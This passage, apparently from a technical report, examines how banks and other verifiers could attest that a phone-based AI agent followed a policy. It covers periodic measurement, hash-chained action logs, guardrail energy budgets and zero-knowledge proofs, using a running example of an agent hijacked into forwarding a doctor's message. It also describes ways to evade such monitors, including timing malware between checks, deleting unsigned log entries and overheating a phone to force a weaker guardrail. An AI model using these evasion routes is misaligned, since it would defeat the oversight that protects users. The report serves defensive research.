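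ERASMUS has two intervals, one between measurements (T_M) and one between collections (T_C). Malware that stays on the device will appear in a record within T_M, but the verifier learns of it only at the next collection. Ignoring processing time, and assuming the two schedules aren't aligned, the delay from infection to discovery averages (T_M + T_C)/2 and can reach T_M + T_C. With a measurement every 10 seconds and a collection every 10 minutes, the average is just over five minutes. Measuring more often would make it harder for malware to hide, but would hardly shorten that delay.

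If the schedule is predictable, malware can still enter the device after one measurement and leave before the next. Carpent and colleagues suggest irregular intervals, which the device would compute from the secret key so that malware couldn't predict them.

In tests on a 1-gigahertz development board, measuring 10 megabytes of memory took 285.6 milliseconds, while handing over stored records took 0.015 milliseconds. Repeating the measurement every 10 seconds would use 2.9% of the processor's time, and repeating it every second would use 29%. A phone has hundreds of times that much memory, so it could measure only selected parts that often, such as the agent's program and the observer.

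### RATA: when did the memory last change?

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues argue that no practical schedule of self-measurements can catch all short-lived malware. In their example, malware needs a million processor cycles to arrive, do its work and erase itself, and measuring 4 kilobytes of program memory takes 3.6 million. To leave no gap big enough for the malware, the device must do less than a million cycles of useful work between measurements. The share of time left for that work is then below

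1 / (1 + 3.6) = 21.7%

The device would spend almost 80% of its time measuring itself.

An alternative, RATA, records when program memory last changed. A small circuit detects each write to that memory and stores the current time where software can read it but not modify it. The attestation covers this stored time. If the owner last updated the device on Monday and the stored time is Wednesday, something changed the code on Wednesday, even if malware has put the original code back.

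Many small devices have no reliable clock, so a second version of RATA stores one of the verifier's challenges instead. Suppose the verifier sends challenges 101, 102 and 103, and the circuit stores 101 when the first arrives. If nobody changes the code, the device still reports 101 when it answers challenge 103. If malware infects the device after it answers 102 and erases itself before 103 arrives, the circuit replaces the stored value with 103, and the verifier knows that the code changed between those two challenges. The device must check that each challenge really comes from the verifier. Otherwise malware could submit 101 again and restore the old value.

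RATA adds less than 5% to the hardware of the microcontroller in the tests, and it makes attestation faster. As long as the code hasn't changed, the device only has to attest the 32-byte stored value. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) reports that this takes roughly 50 milliseconds on a microcontroller with 8 kilobytes of program memory, compared with 1 second for VRASED, the design that RATA extends.

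A phone couldn't use RATA as it stands. Its circuit monitors one fixed area of program memory on a very simple chip, whereas Android loads and compiles code all the time, so the last change would nearly always be recent. RATA would also miss a hijacked agent, because hijacking changes no code.

The idea might still be useful if an observer stored the time of the agent's last policy violation instead of the last change to its code. In the hijacked run, every report after the violation at 70 seconds would include that time, even though the agent had gone back to buying a ticket. The stored value would stay a few bytes long however many actions the agent took. Nobody seems to have built this for agents, and like any other behavioural evidence, it would need a sound policy and a trustworthy observer.

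### What a missing log entry proves

A log of actions gives the bank more detail than a single stored time. The observer can chain the entries with a running hash, as in Rhodes and Kang's design, and sign the latest value from time to time. With the toy hash from the rail app example (the remainder when 7h + n is divided by 101), three entries with the codes 3, 8 and 5 give running hashes of 3, 29 and 6, and the observer signs the 6. If someone deletes the middle entry, the remaining two give 3 and 26, and the 26 doesn't match the signed 6.

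The mismatch proves that the log the bank received differs from the log the observer signed. It doesn't show what the missing entry contained or who removed it, and a storage fault could also cause a mismatch. Earlier signatures help locate the change. If the log matches the value signed at entry 40 but not the one signed at entry 50, the change is in entries 41 to 50.

An attacker can still delete log entries made after the latest signature. A new signature that includes a nonce from the bank exposes the deletion only if the attacker can't tamper with the observer's copy of the log.

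The chain also doesn't reveal actions that were never recorded in it. ERASMUS avoids part of this problem because every record is due at a known time. An agent's actions have no schedule, so three minutes without entries could mean that the agent was idle or that the observer had stopped. The observer can resolve this ambiguity by writing a heartbeat entry every minute, even if the agent has done nothing. A missing heartbeat then shows that recording stopped, but not why.

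### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

The most complete published design for such a schedule comes from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and two security companies. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) object that most attestation in cloud computing checks software when it starts and then assumes that nothing changes. The framework is a draft, and MITRE invited comments on it until 31 August 2026.

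The framework covers programs that run inside TEEs in the cloud, at the edge of a network or on an organisation's own premises. It turns evidence into action in a loop:

1. A gatherer inside the TEE collects evidence about the hardware, the loaded software and the running system.
2. An appraiser, inside or next to the TEE, compares the evidence with approved values and returns "pass", "alert" or "fail".
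3. A publisher signs the result and sends it out. Each result carries a higher number than the last, so an attacker can't replay an old one.
4. The organisation that relies on the program acts on the result. After a "fail", for example, it can withdraw the program's encryption keys or block its traffic.

Spina and colleagues recommend a default interval of 60 seconds, but each organisation can set its own and can demand an immediate check, for instance after a security alert. If the program sends no evidence for two intervals, the publisher reports a failure. Because the publisher might suppress bad results, the appraiser's results also go into a public log that nobody can edit. Comparing the log with the publisher's reports would reveal any suppression.

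The exposure window also depends on how an organisation responds to a failed check. The framework allows it to give a healthy program short-lived credentials and let them expire after a failure. The recommended maximum lifetime is two to three intervals. A violation could start just after a check, and the program could renew its credentials just before the next one. With the default 60-second interval and the longest recommended lifetime, the credentials would then remain valid for 60 + 180 = 240 seconds after the violation began. Revoking them on failure can cut this to little more than a minute.

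Spina and colleagues do not mention phones. The behaviour they cover is that of software: which processes start, which servers they contact and which system calls they make. An attacker who stays within the normal profile raises no alarm. Their framework can attest the configuration of an AI system's guardrails, but they list prompt injection among the threats that generally fall outside infrastructure attestation. They leave attestation between agents to future work.

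For an agent on a server, the framework might catch a hijacking that sent data to an unfamiliar address. It would probably miss the doctor's message, because that would go through a messaging service the agent had permission to use.

### When a phone goes quiet

The rule about two missed intervals suits a server with a steady connection. At the default setting, a phone would fail attestation after two minutes in a railway tunnel. Spina and colleagues recommend completely redeploying a server program that fails, but a bank can't redeploy a customer's phone.

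Android also restricts background work. When a phone lies still and unplugged with its screen off, it can enter a power-saving state called Doze, which postpones most apps' background work and suspends their network access except during brief maintenance windows. Even when the phone is awake, Android's standard scheduler for repeated background jobs has a minimum interval of 15 minutes, so an ordinary app that relied on it couldn't attest every 60 seconds. An observer built into Android could be less restricted, but it would wake the phone more often.

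A lost connection and a sleeping phone need different treatment. If the connection is lost, the observer can keep recording and send the log later, as in ERASMUS. At one record every ten seconds, a buffer that holds 60 records would cover ten minutes. While the phone is asleep, the observer may record nothing, but an agent that runs on the phone can't act then either. The observer could write one entry before the phone sleeps and another when it wakes, and the chain would show that it recorded nothing in between. The bank could then require evidence only for the minutes when the agent was active.

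An attacker can exploit any allowance for missing evidence. Carpent and colleagues consider devices that may abort a measurement when they have urgent work. Malware could abort every measurement or falsely report that the device had done so, and the verifier would need outside information or a policy to decide which aborted measurements to accept. As a compromise, they suggest letting the device postpone an aborted measurement to the end of a longer window. If a phone that normally measured itself every minute could take up to three minutes, an uncompromised phone would fail less often, but short-lived malware would have up to three minutes to enter and leave undetected.

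If a phone stops sending its log, the bank can refuse new payments until it receives the missing part. It doesn't need to know why the log stopped or treat the customer as a fraudster. An attacker who blocks the signal then gains only a delay. Honest customers should lose little, because a phone that can reach the rail company to make a purchase can usually send its log to the bank too.

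## What counts as an acceptable cost on a phone

Collecting evidence more often shortens the exposure window, but each round takes the owner's time and drains the phone's battery. Researchers often call such overhead acceptable, but they mean different things by the word. *BPFroid* (2021), which describes a tracing tool for Android, calls a slowdown of up to 12% acceptable. *KeyDroid* (2025), which measures cryptography on phones, gives anything under three seconds per operation as an example of acceptable performance. A phone owner might accept either one once a day, but not with every tap on the screen.

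### Limits for six costs

Energy is easiest to compare in joules. One joule is one watt for one second, and a 5,000 mAh battery at 3.85 volts holds

5 × 3.85 × 3,600 = 69,300 joules

| Cost | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Delay per action | 0.5 seconds to go unnoticed, 7 seconds at most | Studies of web search |
| Processor time | 2 hours a day awake in the background | Google Play |
| Memory | 2 gigabytes | Assumed, for a phone with 16 gigabytes |
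| Energy | 1% of the battery a day, or 693 joules | Assumed |
| Heat | Back of the phone below 42°C | Research on phone comfort |
| Data sent | 10 megabytes a day | Assumed |

There seems to be no published standard for the three assumed limits, and a reader who prefers other values can scale the results below.

Google Play limits apps' use of wake locks, which keep a phone awake while its screen is off. According to Android Developers' *Raising the bar on battery performance*, Google counts a session as excessive if an app holds wake locks for more than two hours in 24. If 5% of an app's sessions over 28 days are excessive, Google may drop the app from its recommendations or warn shoppers about battery drain. These penalties took effect in March 2026. Some wake locks are exempt, such as those the system holds for audio playback or a data transfer the user started.

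If an attestation app woke the phone once a minute all day, the interval that MITRE's framework recommends for servers, it could spend five seconds on each of the 1,440 rounds before reaching the two-hour limit. Five seconds is plenty for hashing and signing. But the limit is far too loose for an app that runs a language model. At 8 watts, two hours of inference would use 57,600 joules, or 83% of the battery, without breaking the rule.

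Memory is harder to judge because Android fills spare memory with cached apps. Wu and colleagues found 8.83 gigabytes in use on a 16-gigabyte OnePlus 12 right after startup. Android can free some of that, but the user then waits longer to reopen an app. The larger MobileGrail guardrail, at 3.67 gibibytes, exceeds the assumed limit, but the smaller one, at 1.10 gibibytes, fits.

### How long users will wait

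According to research summarised in *Are we collaborative yet?* (2026), people don't reliably notice a web search delay of less than half a second, but they do notice one of more than a second. *Wait for It* (2026) cites the finding that mobile searchers tolerate roughly four times as much delay as desktop users, becoming dissatisfied after about 7 to 10 seconds.

Chatbot users seem less sensitive to delay. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), an AI assistant replied after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. At 2 seconds, 26.6% of participants said they had noticed a delay, compared with 66.3% at 9 seconds and 81.5% at 20. About 45% said the delays had little or no effect on them, and about 31% took them as a sign that the AI was thinking.

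Speed mattered more in spoken-style conversation with virtual characters. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants favoured the character that answered in 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds. If speed had made no difference, each count would have been about 18.

A phone agent differs from all of these because it can make the user wait dozens of times in one task. MobileGrail's five seconds per action would meet a seven-second limit, but the waits add up over a ticket purchase, so the whole task should have a limit too. That limit could be higher when the agent works in the background, as Gemini's screen automation does, because the user is doing something else.

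A delay before a payment might even be useful. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites research in which deliberate slowdowns encouraged people to reflect and rely less on automation. Displaying the payee and the amount for five seconds could help the user catch a mistake, though the same delay before scrolling through a timetable would only annoy her.

Google has used a stricter limit for its own integrity checks. *DROIDCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) tested the cryptography of about 600 million Android devices through Play Integrity. It stopped each run after one second to protect the user experience, in line with the resources that existing integrity checks use. Some phones completed hundreds of cryptographic operations in that time, while MobileGrail would need more than a second to read the first screen.

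### Running a small model

The language model is the part of a guardrail that uses the most of the phone's resources. According to *MNN-AECS* (2025), models for phones typically have up to 3 billion weights, and generating text with them can raise a device's power draw to 8 to 10 watts. At an assumed 10 tokens a second, that is 0.8 to 1 joule per token.

*EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement with a similar result. A phone running at full speed answered about 500 prompts before its battery ran out. With a 69,300-joule battery, that would be about 139 joules per prompt, although the figure depends on the phone and on the length of the prompts and answers.

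Neither figure describes a guardrail well. A chatbot usually reads a short question and writes a long answer, while a guardrail reads a whole screen and may write a single sentence. Zou and colleagues report that a phone reads each prompt token 15 to 25 times as fast as it writes one. Assuming a screen and its history come to 1,500 tokens, reading them would take as long as writing 60 to 100 tokens. Reading could therefore take up most of a guardrail's time when its answers are short.

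This limits how much a guardrail could gain from EnerInfer, which saves energy by slowing the NPU and memory while the model writes. On a phone running the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2 model, writing 20% more slowly produced 40% more tokens per joule of NPU and memory energy. The energy saving for whole devices was at most 11%.

EnerInfer can slow the model down without inconveniencing the user, because people read only about 5 tokens a second and phones generate 10 or more. Slowing a guardrail does make the user wait longer, because nobody reads its reasoning as it appears and the agent can't act until the verdict arrives.

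Heat limits long tasks. Zou and colleagues say the back of a phone should stay below 42°C, and warn that back-to-back inference can keep raising its temperature. A processor can reach 80°C during inference, according to *MNN-AECS*. When a phone gets too hot, it lowers its clock speed. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) explains that this can increase the total energy used, because the same work takes longer.

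The same paper suggests switching to a smaller model when the phone reaches a set temperature. This makes sense for a chatbot but could weaken a guardrail. If the smaller model missed more attacks, an attacker could trigger the switch by heating the phone, for example with a web page that kept the processor busy. The signed verdict would need to identify which model made it, so that a bank could refuse a payment that only the weaker model had checked. With MobileGrail, the switch might not help, because the smaller model took longer per action than the larger one.

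### Signing and tracing

Signing is cheap if the message is short. The authors of *KeyDroid* timed it on a Pixel 8, in the TEE and in the more tamper-resistant StrongBox:

| Size of signed data | TEE | StrongBox |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 mebibytes | 0.02 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| 1 mebibyte | 0.48 seconds | 9.05 seconds |
| 4 mebibytes | 1.76 seconds | 35.91 seconds |

An observer should therefore compute the log's hash itself and give the secure hardware only the 32-byte result to sign. It should also reuse its key, because creating a new 2,048-bit key for RSA, an older signature method, took 1.93 seconds in the TEE and 9.22 seconds in StrongBox. This delay matters for Android Key Attestation, which requires a new key for each fresh description of the phone, although apps can choose a faster type of key.

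A bank that insisted on StrongBox would exclude most customers. When Moghimi and colleagues collected their data in 2024, only 8.7% of devices with at least 12 gigabytes of memory supported it, along with 7.2% of mid-range devices and 0.2% of cheap ones. The share was growing, and reached 11.5% among premium and mid-range devices made that year. Nearly all devices without StrongBox had a TEE.

Signing also fails occasionally. Across 213 billion attempts with ECDSA, a common signature method, about 0.04% produced an error. A phone that signed 200 times a day would see one failure every 11 days. But faulty phone models caused most of the errors, and without them the rate was about 0.0002%, or one failure in seven years. On most phones, a missing signature is much more likely to come from a lost connection or an attack than from a signing error.

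Tracing adds continuous overhead, because the tracer runs whenever the traced program does. In *WOOTdroid*, Althaus, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) traced system calls on two Pixel 9 phones running Android 16. Their tracer lowered single-core benchmark scores by 3.6% and multi-core scores by 0.9%, compared with 5.9% and 2.9% for Android's existing tool, ftrace.

For attestation, missed events matter even more. Althaus and colleagues ran both tools side by side on 100 popular apps. Of all the events that either tool recorded, ftrace missed an average of about 38% and WOOTdroid about 4%. The researchers could match events between the two logs only approximately, but a bank still couldn't treat an event's absence from either log as proof that it did not happen.

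WOOTdroid's second part decodes Binder messages, which partly fills the gap in what AEGIS can observe on Android. It can recover a text message's recipient and content even if the app avoids Android's normal programming interface. The 3.6% doesn't include this decoding.

The test phones were rooted, which gave the researchers full control of Android. Rooting usually requires an unlocked bootloader, so a customer's phone with the tracer installed this way would fail the device checks that banks already use. Althaus and colleagues conclude that only the phone's manufacturer could realistically build the tracer into the system.

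Tracing fewer events slows a phone less. In the *BPFroid* tests, on an older Pixel 3a XL, recording every system call of every app slowed multi-core work by 12%, but recording 106 selected events slowed it by 4.3%. An app can also trace a few of its own functions. On a Xiaomi phone, *XTrace* (2025) added less than 0.01 milliseconds per call and less than 1% to processor use. Tracing a few functions would be enough to log "send message" or "make payment", but an attacker can bypass a tracer inside an app more easily than one in the kernel.

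### Protected memory

Isolation can add almost no overhead or a great deal, depending on whether the protected program can use the NPU. Wu and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a development board. Processing a 128-token prompt took 1.94 seconds on the NPU in ordinary memory and 30.06 seconds on the main processor in TrustZone's secure world, where the NPU was unavailable. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in earlier designs, which either run only on the main processor or require large changes to manufacturers' proprietary software.

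When the secure world permanently reserved 8 gigabytes of memory, a database on the same board handled 43% fewer transactions. When it released the memory after every request, the model took 2.54 times as long to produce its first token. FlexServe avoids most of both slowdowns by letting the main operating system reclaim protected memory without being able to read it. With FlexServe, other programs kept 97.2% of their normal performance.

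Much less is known about protected virtual machines. Programs in Android's virtual machines today are typically small and have strict resource limits, according to *A Linux VM on Android via AVF* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025). AttestLLM's checks fit in a virtual machine with 512 megabytes, but a guardrail would need several times as much.

Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture may do better than TrustZone without the NPU. In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025), protected inference took 17% to 22% more instructions. Reading inputs took 44% to 100% more, which could matter for a guardrail that receives a screenshot at every step. But instruction counts don't translate directly into seconds or joules, and none of these isolation figures comes from a commercial phone.

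### A day's energy budget

These measurements make it possible to estimate what attestation would cost in a day:

daily energy = actions × (logging + share judged × energy per judgement) + signatures × energy per signature

The result depends on several assumed values:

| Quantity | Value | Measured or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 200 | Assumed |
| Logging | 0.02 joules per action | Assumed, 10 milliseconds at 2 watts |
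| Judgement | 40 joules each | About 5 seconds measured for MobileGrail; 8 watts assumed, based on *MNN-AECS* |
| Signatures per day | 200 | Assumed, one per action |
| Signature | 0.04 joules each | 0.02 seconds measured on a Pixel 8; 2 watts assumed |

Ten milliseconds of logging would allow for 1,000 traced calls per action at XTrace's speed, so that value is probably generous. With a judge on 5% of the actions, the sum is

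200 × (0.02 + 0.05 × 40) + 200 × 0.04 = 412 joules

| Case | Logging | Judging | Signing | Total | Share of battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging alone | 4 joules | 0 | 8 joules | 12 joules | 0.02% |
| Judge on every action | 4 joules | 8,000 joules | 8 joules | 8,012 joules | 11.6% |
| Judge on 5% of actions | 4 joules | 400 joules | 8 joules | 412 joules | 0.6% |

Judging accounts for 97% of the total energy use even when the phone judges only one action in 20. The daily limit of 693 joules allows about 17 judgements, so judging every tap would use up the allowance about halfway through one 30-tap ticket purchase.

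The energy per judgement is the least certain value. If a judgement used as much energy as one of the 500 prompts that a full charge can run, battery use would be much higher: judging every action would take 40% of the battery, and judging 5% of actions would take 2%, which is twice the limit.

The figure could also be lower, because the 8 watts cover the whole phone, including parts that would be on anyway. Zou and colleagues compared a phone that polished text locally with one that sent the text to the cloud, and the local version drew at least 1.38 times as much power. By that ratio, inference would account for about 2.2 of the 8 watts, or 11 joules per judgement. Judging every action would then use 3.2% of the battery, which is still too much, while judging 5% of actions would use under 0.2%. But the lower figure applies only if the judge doesn't prolong the task. If the phone stays awake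 for an extra five seconds at each tap, all the power it draws during that time should be counted.

The number of actions matters as much as the energy used to judge each one. Two hundred taps are roughly seven ticket purchases. If the agent could make each purchase with four function calls, the phone would judge only 28 actions, using 1,120 joules, or 1.6% of the battery. That is above the limit but far below the 11.6% for 200 taps, and the phone would still judge every action.

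The formula leaves out three costs that could upset the result:

- **Sending the evidence.** If every signature woke the phone's radio separately, at an assumed 5 joules a time, 200 signatures would use 1,000 joules. The phone should send evidence along with data that the agent is sending anyway.
- **Tracing system calls.** Suppose the phone draws 3 watts in use and WOOTdroid's 3.6% slowdown means 3.6% more energy, both assumed. Half an hour of tracing would take 194 joules, but four hours would take 1,555, or 2.2% of the battery. A phone could afford to trace the agent's tasks, but not everything its owner does.
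- **Attesting the model.** For the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model in its 8-bit version, Zhang and colleagues measured 5.7% more energy per token with AttestLLM. If the agent's own model used 40 joules per action, the checks would add 456 joules a day.

A local agent of that size would use 8,000 joules a day. Someone who accepted that might not object to the 456 joules, but running a judge on every action would double the agent's consumption.

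### The mechanisms side by side

The mechanisms were measured against different baselines, so their figures can't be ranked or added together. The table gives one figure per mechanism, with its source.

| Mechanism | Overhead | Hardware | A phone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play Integrity, standard request | A few hundred milliseconds per verdict | Android phones | Yes |
| Signature in the TEE | 0.02 seconds for 0.01 mebibytes | Pixel 8 | Yes |
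| C-FLAT, control flow | At most 0.13% of a pump's delivery time | Raspberry Pi 2 | No |
| ReCFA, control flow | 42.3% longer running time | Cloud server | No |
| AttestLLM, model identity | 9.3% longer per token for 4-bit models | Eight-core Arm processor with Android 13 | Not stated |
| Sable, proof of inference | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | Server graphics chip | No |
| AEGIS, actions against a policy | 24.0% longer to open a file | 256-core server | No |
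| Proof of Execution, signed log | 2.7 milliseconds per execution | Desktop PC | No |
| WOOTdroid, system-call tracing | 3.6% lower single-core score | Pixel 9, rooted | Yes |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | 38.0% longer for the agent's response | Rented server | No |
| MobileGrail, guardrail alone | 4.70 seconds per action | Snapdragon 8 Elite reference phone | Yes |
| FlexServe, protected inference | 3.0% slower text generation | Development board | No |
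| ERASMUS, repeated measurement | 2.9% of processor time, every 10 seconds | 1-gigahertz development board | No |

The four phone measurements cover basic device checks, signatures, tracing and an unprotected guardrail. All the measurements of mechanisms that would tie the guardrail's verdict to signed evidence come from other hardware.

None of the four gives energy in joules, partly because commercial phones usually have no sensor for the power of a single part, such as the NPU. Software can estimate that power instead, but *Sustainability Is Not Linear* warns that the estimates drift during long inference, when the processor keeps changing speed to control its temperature. Settling the budget would require running a guardrail on a phone with an external power meter for long enough to warm up the phone.

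### Sending the evidence to a server

A phone could avoid most of the computation by having a server judge the agent's actions. The amount of data it would send depends on whether the server uses structured records or screenshots. A structured record of a function call might take 1 kilobyte, so 200 actions a day would take 0.2 megabytes. Sending a screenshot of every action, at an assumed 300 kilobytes each, would take 60 megabytes a day, or 1.8 gigabytes a month. If the server judged only 5% of actions but also used the three previous screenshots for each, the phone would send 12 megabytes a day, slightly above the assumed limit.

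Replacing MobileGrail on the phone with Gemini 3.8 Flash over the network would hardly change the delay, because the two took about the same time. A slow connection would add to the delay, since uploading one screenshot at 5 megabits a second takes about half a second. With no connection, the agent would have to stop or continue without its actions being judged.

A server judge saves less energy than one might expect, because the phone still draws power while it waits for the answer. Zou and colleagues' ratio implies that a phone drawing 8 watts for local inference would draw about 5.8 watts while using the cloud. Over five seconds, that is 29 joules instead of 40. Judging every action on a server would still use 8.4% of the battery if the phone stayed fully awake for each verdict, or 1.7% if the server answered in one second. A background task with the screen off would use less in both cases,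 since the ratio comes from text polishing with the phone in use.

Judging actions on a server makes more sense for an agent whose model already runs in the cloud. Gemini's screen automation sends Google screenshots as it works, so a guardrail in the same data centre could check each action before the phone received it. A fast guardrail would add almost no data and little delay. The phone would only have to log and sign what it did, which uses about 12 joules a day in the budget above. A bank that wanted to judge the screens on its own server would need a second copy of them.

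## Who checks the evidence, and what it reveals about the user

A bank that checked the agent's screens on its own server would see the user's inbox as well as her payment. An employer or a phone maker might want different evidence, and each could misuse a full record of the agent's actions differently. The choice of verifier therefore affects what the phone should send.

### Five possible verifiers

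Suppose the record of the hijacked ticket purchase includes the text of every email and message that the agent handled:

| Verifier | What it needs to know | What the full record would reveal to it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | What the agent did, in plain words | That the agent forwarded her doctor's message |
| The phone maker | Whether the observer works, and which agents break rules | Her appointment, her health and her travel plans |
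| The bank | Whether the payment follows from her request | Her appointment and her health |
| Her employer | Whether the agent mishandled company data | Her health, and where she is going on Friday |
| The network operator | Whether an agent is contacting a dangerous server | Messages that encryption normally hides from it |

The user is entitled to the whole record, but she needs it in a readable form. A compromised phone could show her a false record, so she would have to check the signature on a second device.

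The bank needs an answer within seconds, before it releases the payment. The phone maker could manage with counts of broken rules across many phones.

An employer usually investigates after something has gone wrong, so it could leave the record on the phone until then. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, propose a minimised event record for security teams that manage many devices, and would allow a more detailed examination only for a defined purpose. They also warn that processing data on the device does not by itself make it private, because an assistant can combine data from several apps and keep what it derives. An action log also combines and keeps data, putting the user's emails, messages and payments in one file that anyone who unlocks the phone might read.

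The route the evidence takes can also reveal information about the user. If the phone maker is the verifier and the bank forwards evidence to it, the maker learns which bank the customer uses and when her agent is active. If the phone instead collects a signed result from the maker and passes it to the bank, the maker need not learn which bank it was for.

A bank could also hire an outside verifier. CNA's *2 tech firms team up to build network* reports that Affinidi and Terminal 3 announced such a service, Tenon, in November 2026. Tenon is meant to check agents' identity and authority, handle protected data in enclaves, and keep an audit trail that nobody can alter. The article describes the companies' plans and gives no test results. Tenon would check only the calls that agents send through it, so an agent that operates a messaging app by tapping the screen could avoid it.

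### A verdict made on the phone

The phone can apply the policy itself and send the bank only a signed result containing the hash of the policy, the bank's nonce, and either "compliant" or "violation". The bank can then tell the two ticket purchases apart without learning anything about the doctor.

In exchange, the bank loses the ability to recompute the verdict. If a bug made the phone's checker ignore forwarded messages, the hijacked purchase would get a valid "compliant" verdict, and nobody outside the phone could see the mistake. With the full log, the bank could apply a corrected policy later.

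Even a short result reveals something about the user. If a policy hash matches a template for pharmacy orders, the bank can infer what sort of shopping its customer does. Broader templates would reveal less, but they would also allow the agent to do more. The phone should use a different signing key for each company, because otherwise the bank and the rail company could use the shared key to match their records.

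The bank could also pass a signed verdict to an insurer, for example. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a type of proof that only one named auditor can check. Nobody else can distinguish a real proof from a simulated one, so it would be worthless to the insurer, but the bank couldn't use it to convince a court either.

### Logs that stay closed

A phone can instead keep the log and send the bank only a digest of it, as Aura can. If the customer later disputes a payment, she opens the log to the bank, which checks it against the digest. Until then, the bank learns nothing about the agent's actions and has no grounds for stopping a hijacked payment. The bank also needs a rule for logs that no longer exist, because if it always holds the customer responsible, she loses her claim when somebody steals her phone.

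A plain hash doesn't hide predictable text. If a log entry names one of 1,000 clinics, the bank can hash all 1,000 possible entries and see which one matches. The observer should therefore add a long random number, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it, and keep the salt secret until the user reveals the entry.

With selective disclosure, the user opens only part of the log. The observer hashes each field of an entry separately, with its own salt, and signs the full list of hashes. The phone then opens only the "type of action" field for the bank:

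- **Honest purchase:** search, read, open app, pay.
- **Hijacked purchase:** search, read, open app, send message, open app, pay.

If the policy forbids messages, the type field of the message's entry is enough to reveal the attack, and the bank doesn't see who received the message or what it contained. The phone has to open the type field of every entry, because it could otherwise leave out the message's entry.

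The method fails if the user also asked her agent to text her sister, because "send message" then appears in both purchases. The bank would have to read the message text to tell the two purchases apart.

### Proving that a hidden price is below the limit

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden field obeys a rule without revealing the field's value. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) uses one to show that a client's share order is within a limit without revealing the order's size.

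The same method works for the ticket. The bank sees the price anyway, so suppose the user's employer manages her phone and wants to know only that her agent paid less than 40 pounds. In whole pounds, the proof would work like this:

1. The phone hides the price *v* in a commitment, C = vG + rH. G and H are public values, and *r* is a random number that the phone keeps secret.
2. The employer computes 39G − C. This is a commitment to 39 − v, although the employer doesn't know *v*.
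3. The phone proves that the hidden number 39 − v lies between 0 and 2³² − 1, so it can't be negative.

In a small example, G = 3, H = 5, and C is the remainder after dividing by 101. For a price of 34 and *r* = 7, 3 × 34 + 5 × 7 = 137, so C is 36. Every price from 0 to 100 gives 36 for some value of *r*, so the employer can't work back to 34. The employer computes 39 × 3 − 36 = 81, which is a commitment to the hidden number 39 − 34 = 5.

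In the last step, the phone writes the hidden number, 5, in binary and proves that each digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. If the price were 340, the hidden number would be −301. In a real system, that wraps round to a number with far more than 32 binary digits, so the proof fails. Real systems also use points on an elliptic curve for G and H, because with numbers as small as 3 and 5 the phone could easily find another price that fits the same commitment.

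Gopalakrishna's software took 6.2 milliseconds to make a proof of this kind and 1.0 millisecond to check it, using one virtual processor on a server. The proof was 608 bytes.

A more general prototype comes from Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*. It proves that an agent's plan satisfies a policy while keeping the plan and the agent's private attributes hidden. They ran it 20 times on a desktop computer with an eight-core AMD Ryzen 7 7700 processor and 32 gigabytes of memory:

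| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Preparing the secret inputs | 61.9 milliseconds |
| Making the proof | 351.9 milliseconds |
| Checking the proof | 309.4 milliseconds |

These times include starting the software, so they can't be compared fairly with Gopalakrishna's. Neither prototype ran on a phone. A phone five times slower than the desktop would need about two seconds to prepare and prove a plan, which would be acceptable before a payment.

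Proving something about a whole action log would take much longer. The prototype's calculation has only 531 constraints, the elementary equations that the proof covers. The plan is supposed to match a SHA-256 hash, but computing one usually takes tens of thousands of constraints, so the prototype presumably does that outside the proof. Assuming 30,000 constraints per entry, hashing a 30-entry log inside the proof would take 900,000 constraints, about 1,700 times the prototype's total. Hash functions designed for zero-knowledge proofs, such as Poseidon, need only a few hundred constraints per hash, so an observer should use one of those for its log.

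The zero-knowledge proof also covers only what the phone committed to, so it still depends on a trustworthy observer. A compromised phone could commit to a price of 34 pounds and pay 340. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and suggests having the source of the data, here the rail company, sign the commitment. Another option, which Gopalakrishna has tested only with a mock attestation service, is to tie the proof to an attestation of the program that read the price. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out a related gap: proof that a policy allows a request doesn't show that the phone carried out that request rather than another.

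### Rules that need somebody's judgement

Checking a price limit takes only arithmetic, but it takes judgement to decide whether a text to the user's sister says what the user wanted. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study checks that rely on an outside source, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. They prove that no method can make every check of this kind zero-knowledge, even if both sides have plenty of time.

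The verifier has to consult the outside source about the secret, which makes it difficult to keep the secret private. A company that wants a secret molecule tested must submit the molecule. Likewise, a bank can't ask an independent judge about the text to the sister unless it has the text. The theorem rules out a general method, but particular rules may still have private proofs, as the price limit does.

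Chiesa and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears if the outside source signs its answers. In one of their examples, an employer needs to know that an employee is fit to work at heights but should not see her medical records. A physician can sign the medical judgements, and the proof shows that signed judgements support the conclusion.

On a phone, a guardrail in protected memory could sign "allow" for each action it approved, and the phone would prove to the bank that it held a valid signature for every action in the log. The guardrail would process everything, but no person or company would have to see it. The bank would have to accept the guardrail's errors without being able to find them.

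### Who decides which phones count

All these methods require the bank to trust the phone's hardware and software. Google and Apple argue that they should vet what runs on phones because they have the means and the incentive to protect users. In a response to the European Commission, Apple (2026) describes an operating system's maker as the steward of its users' security, and argues that app developers do not have the same incentive to protect them.

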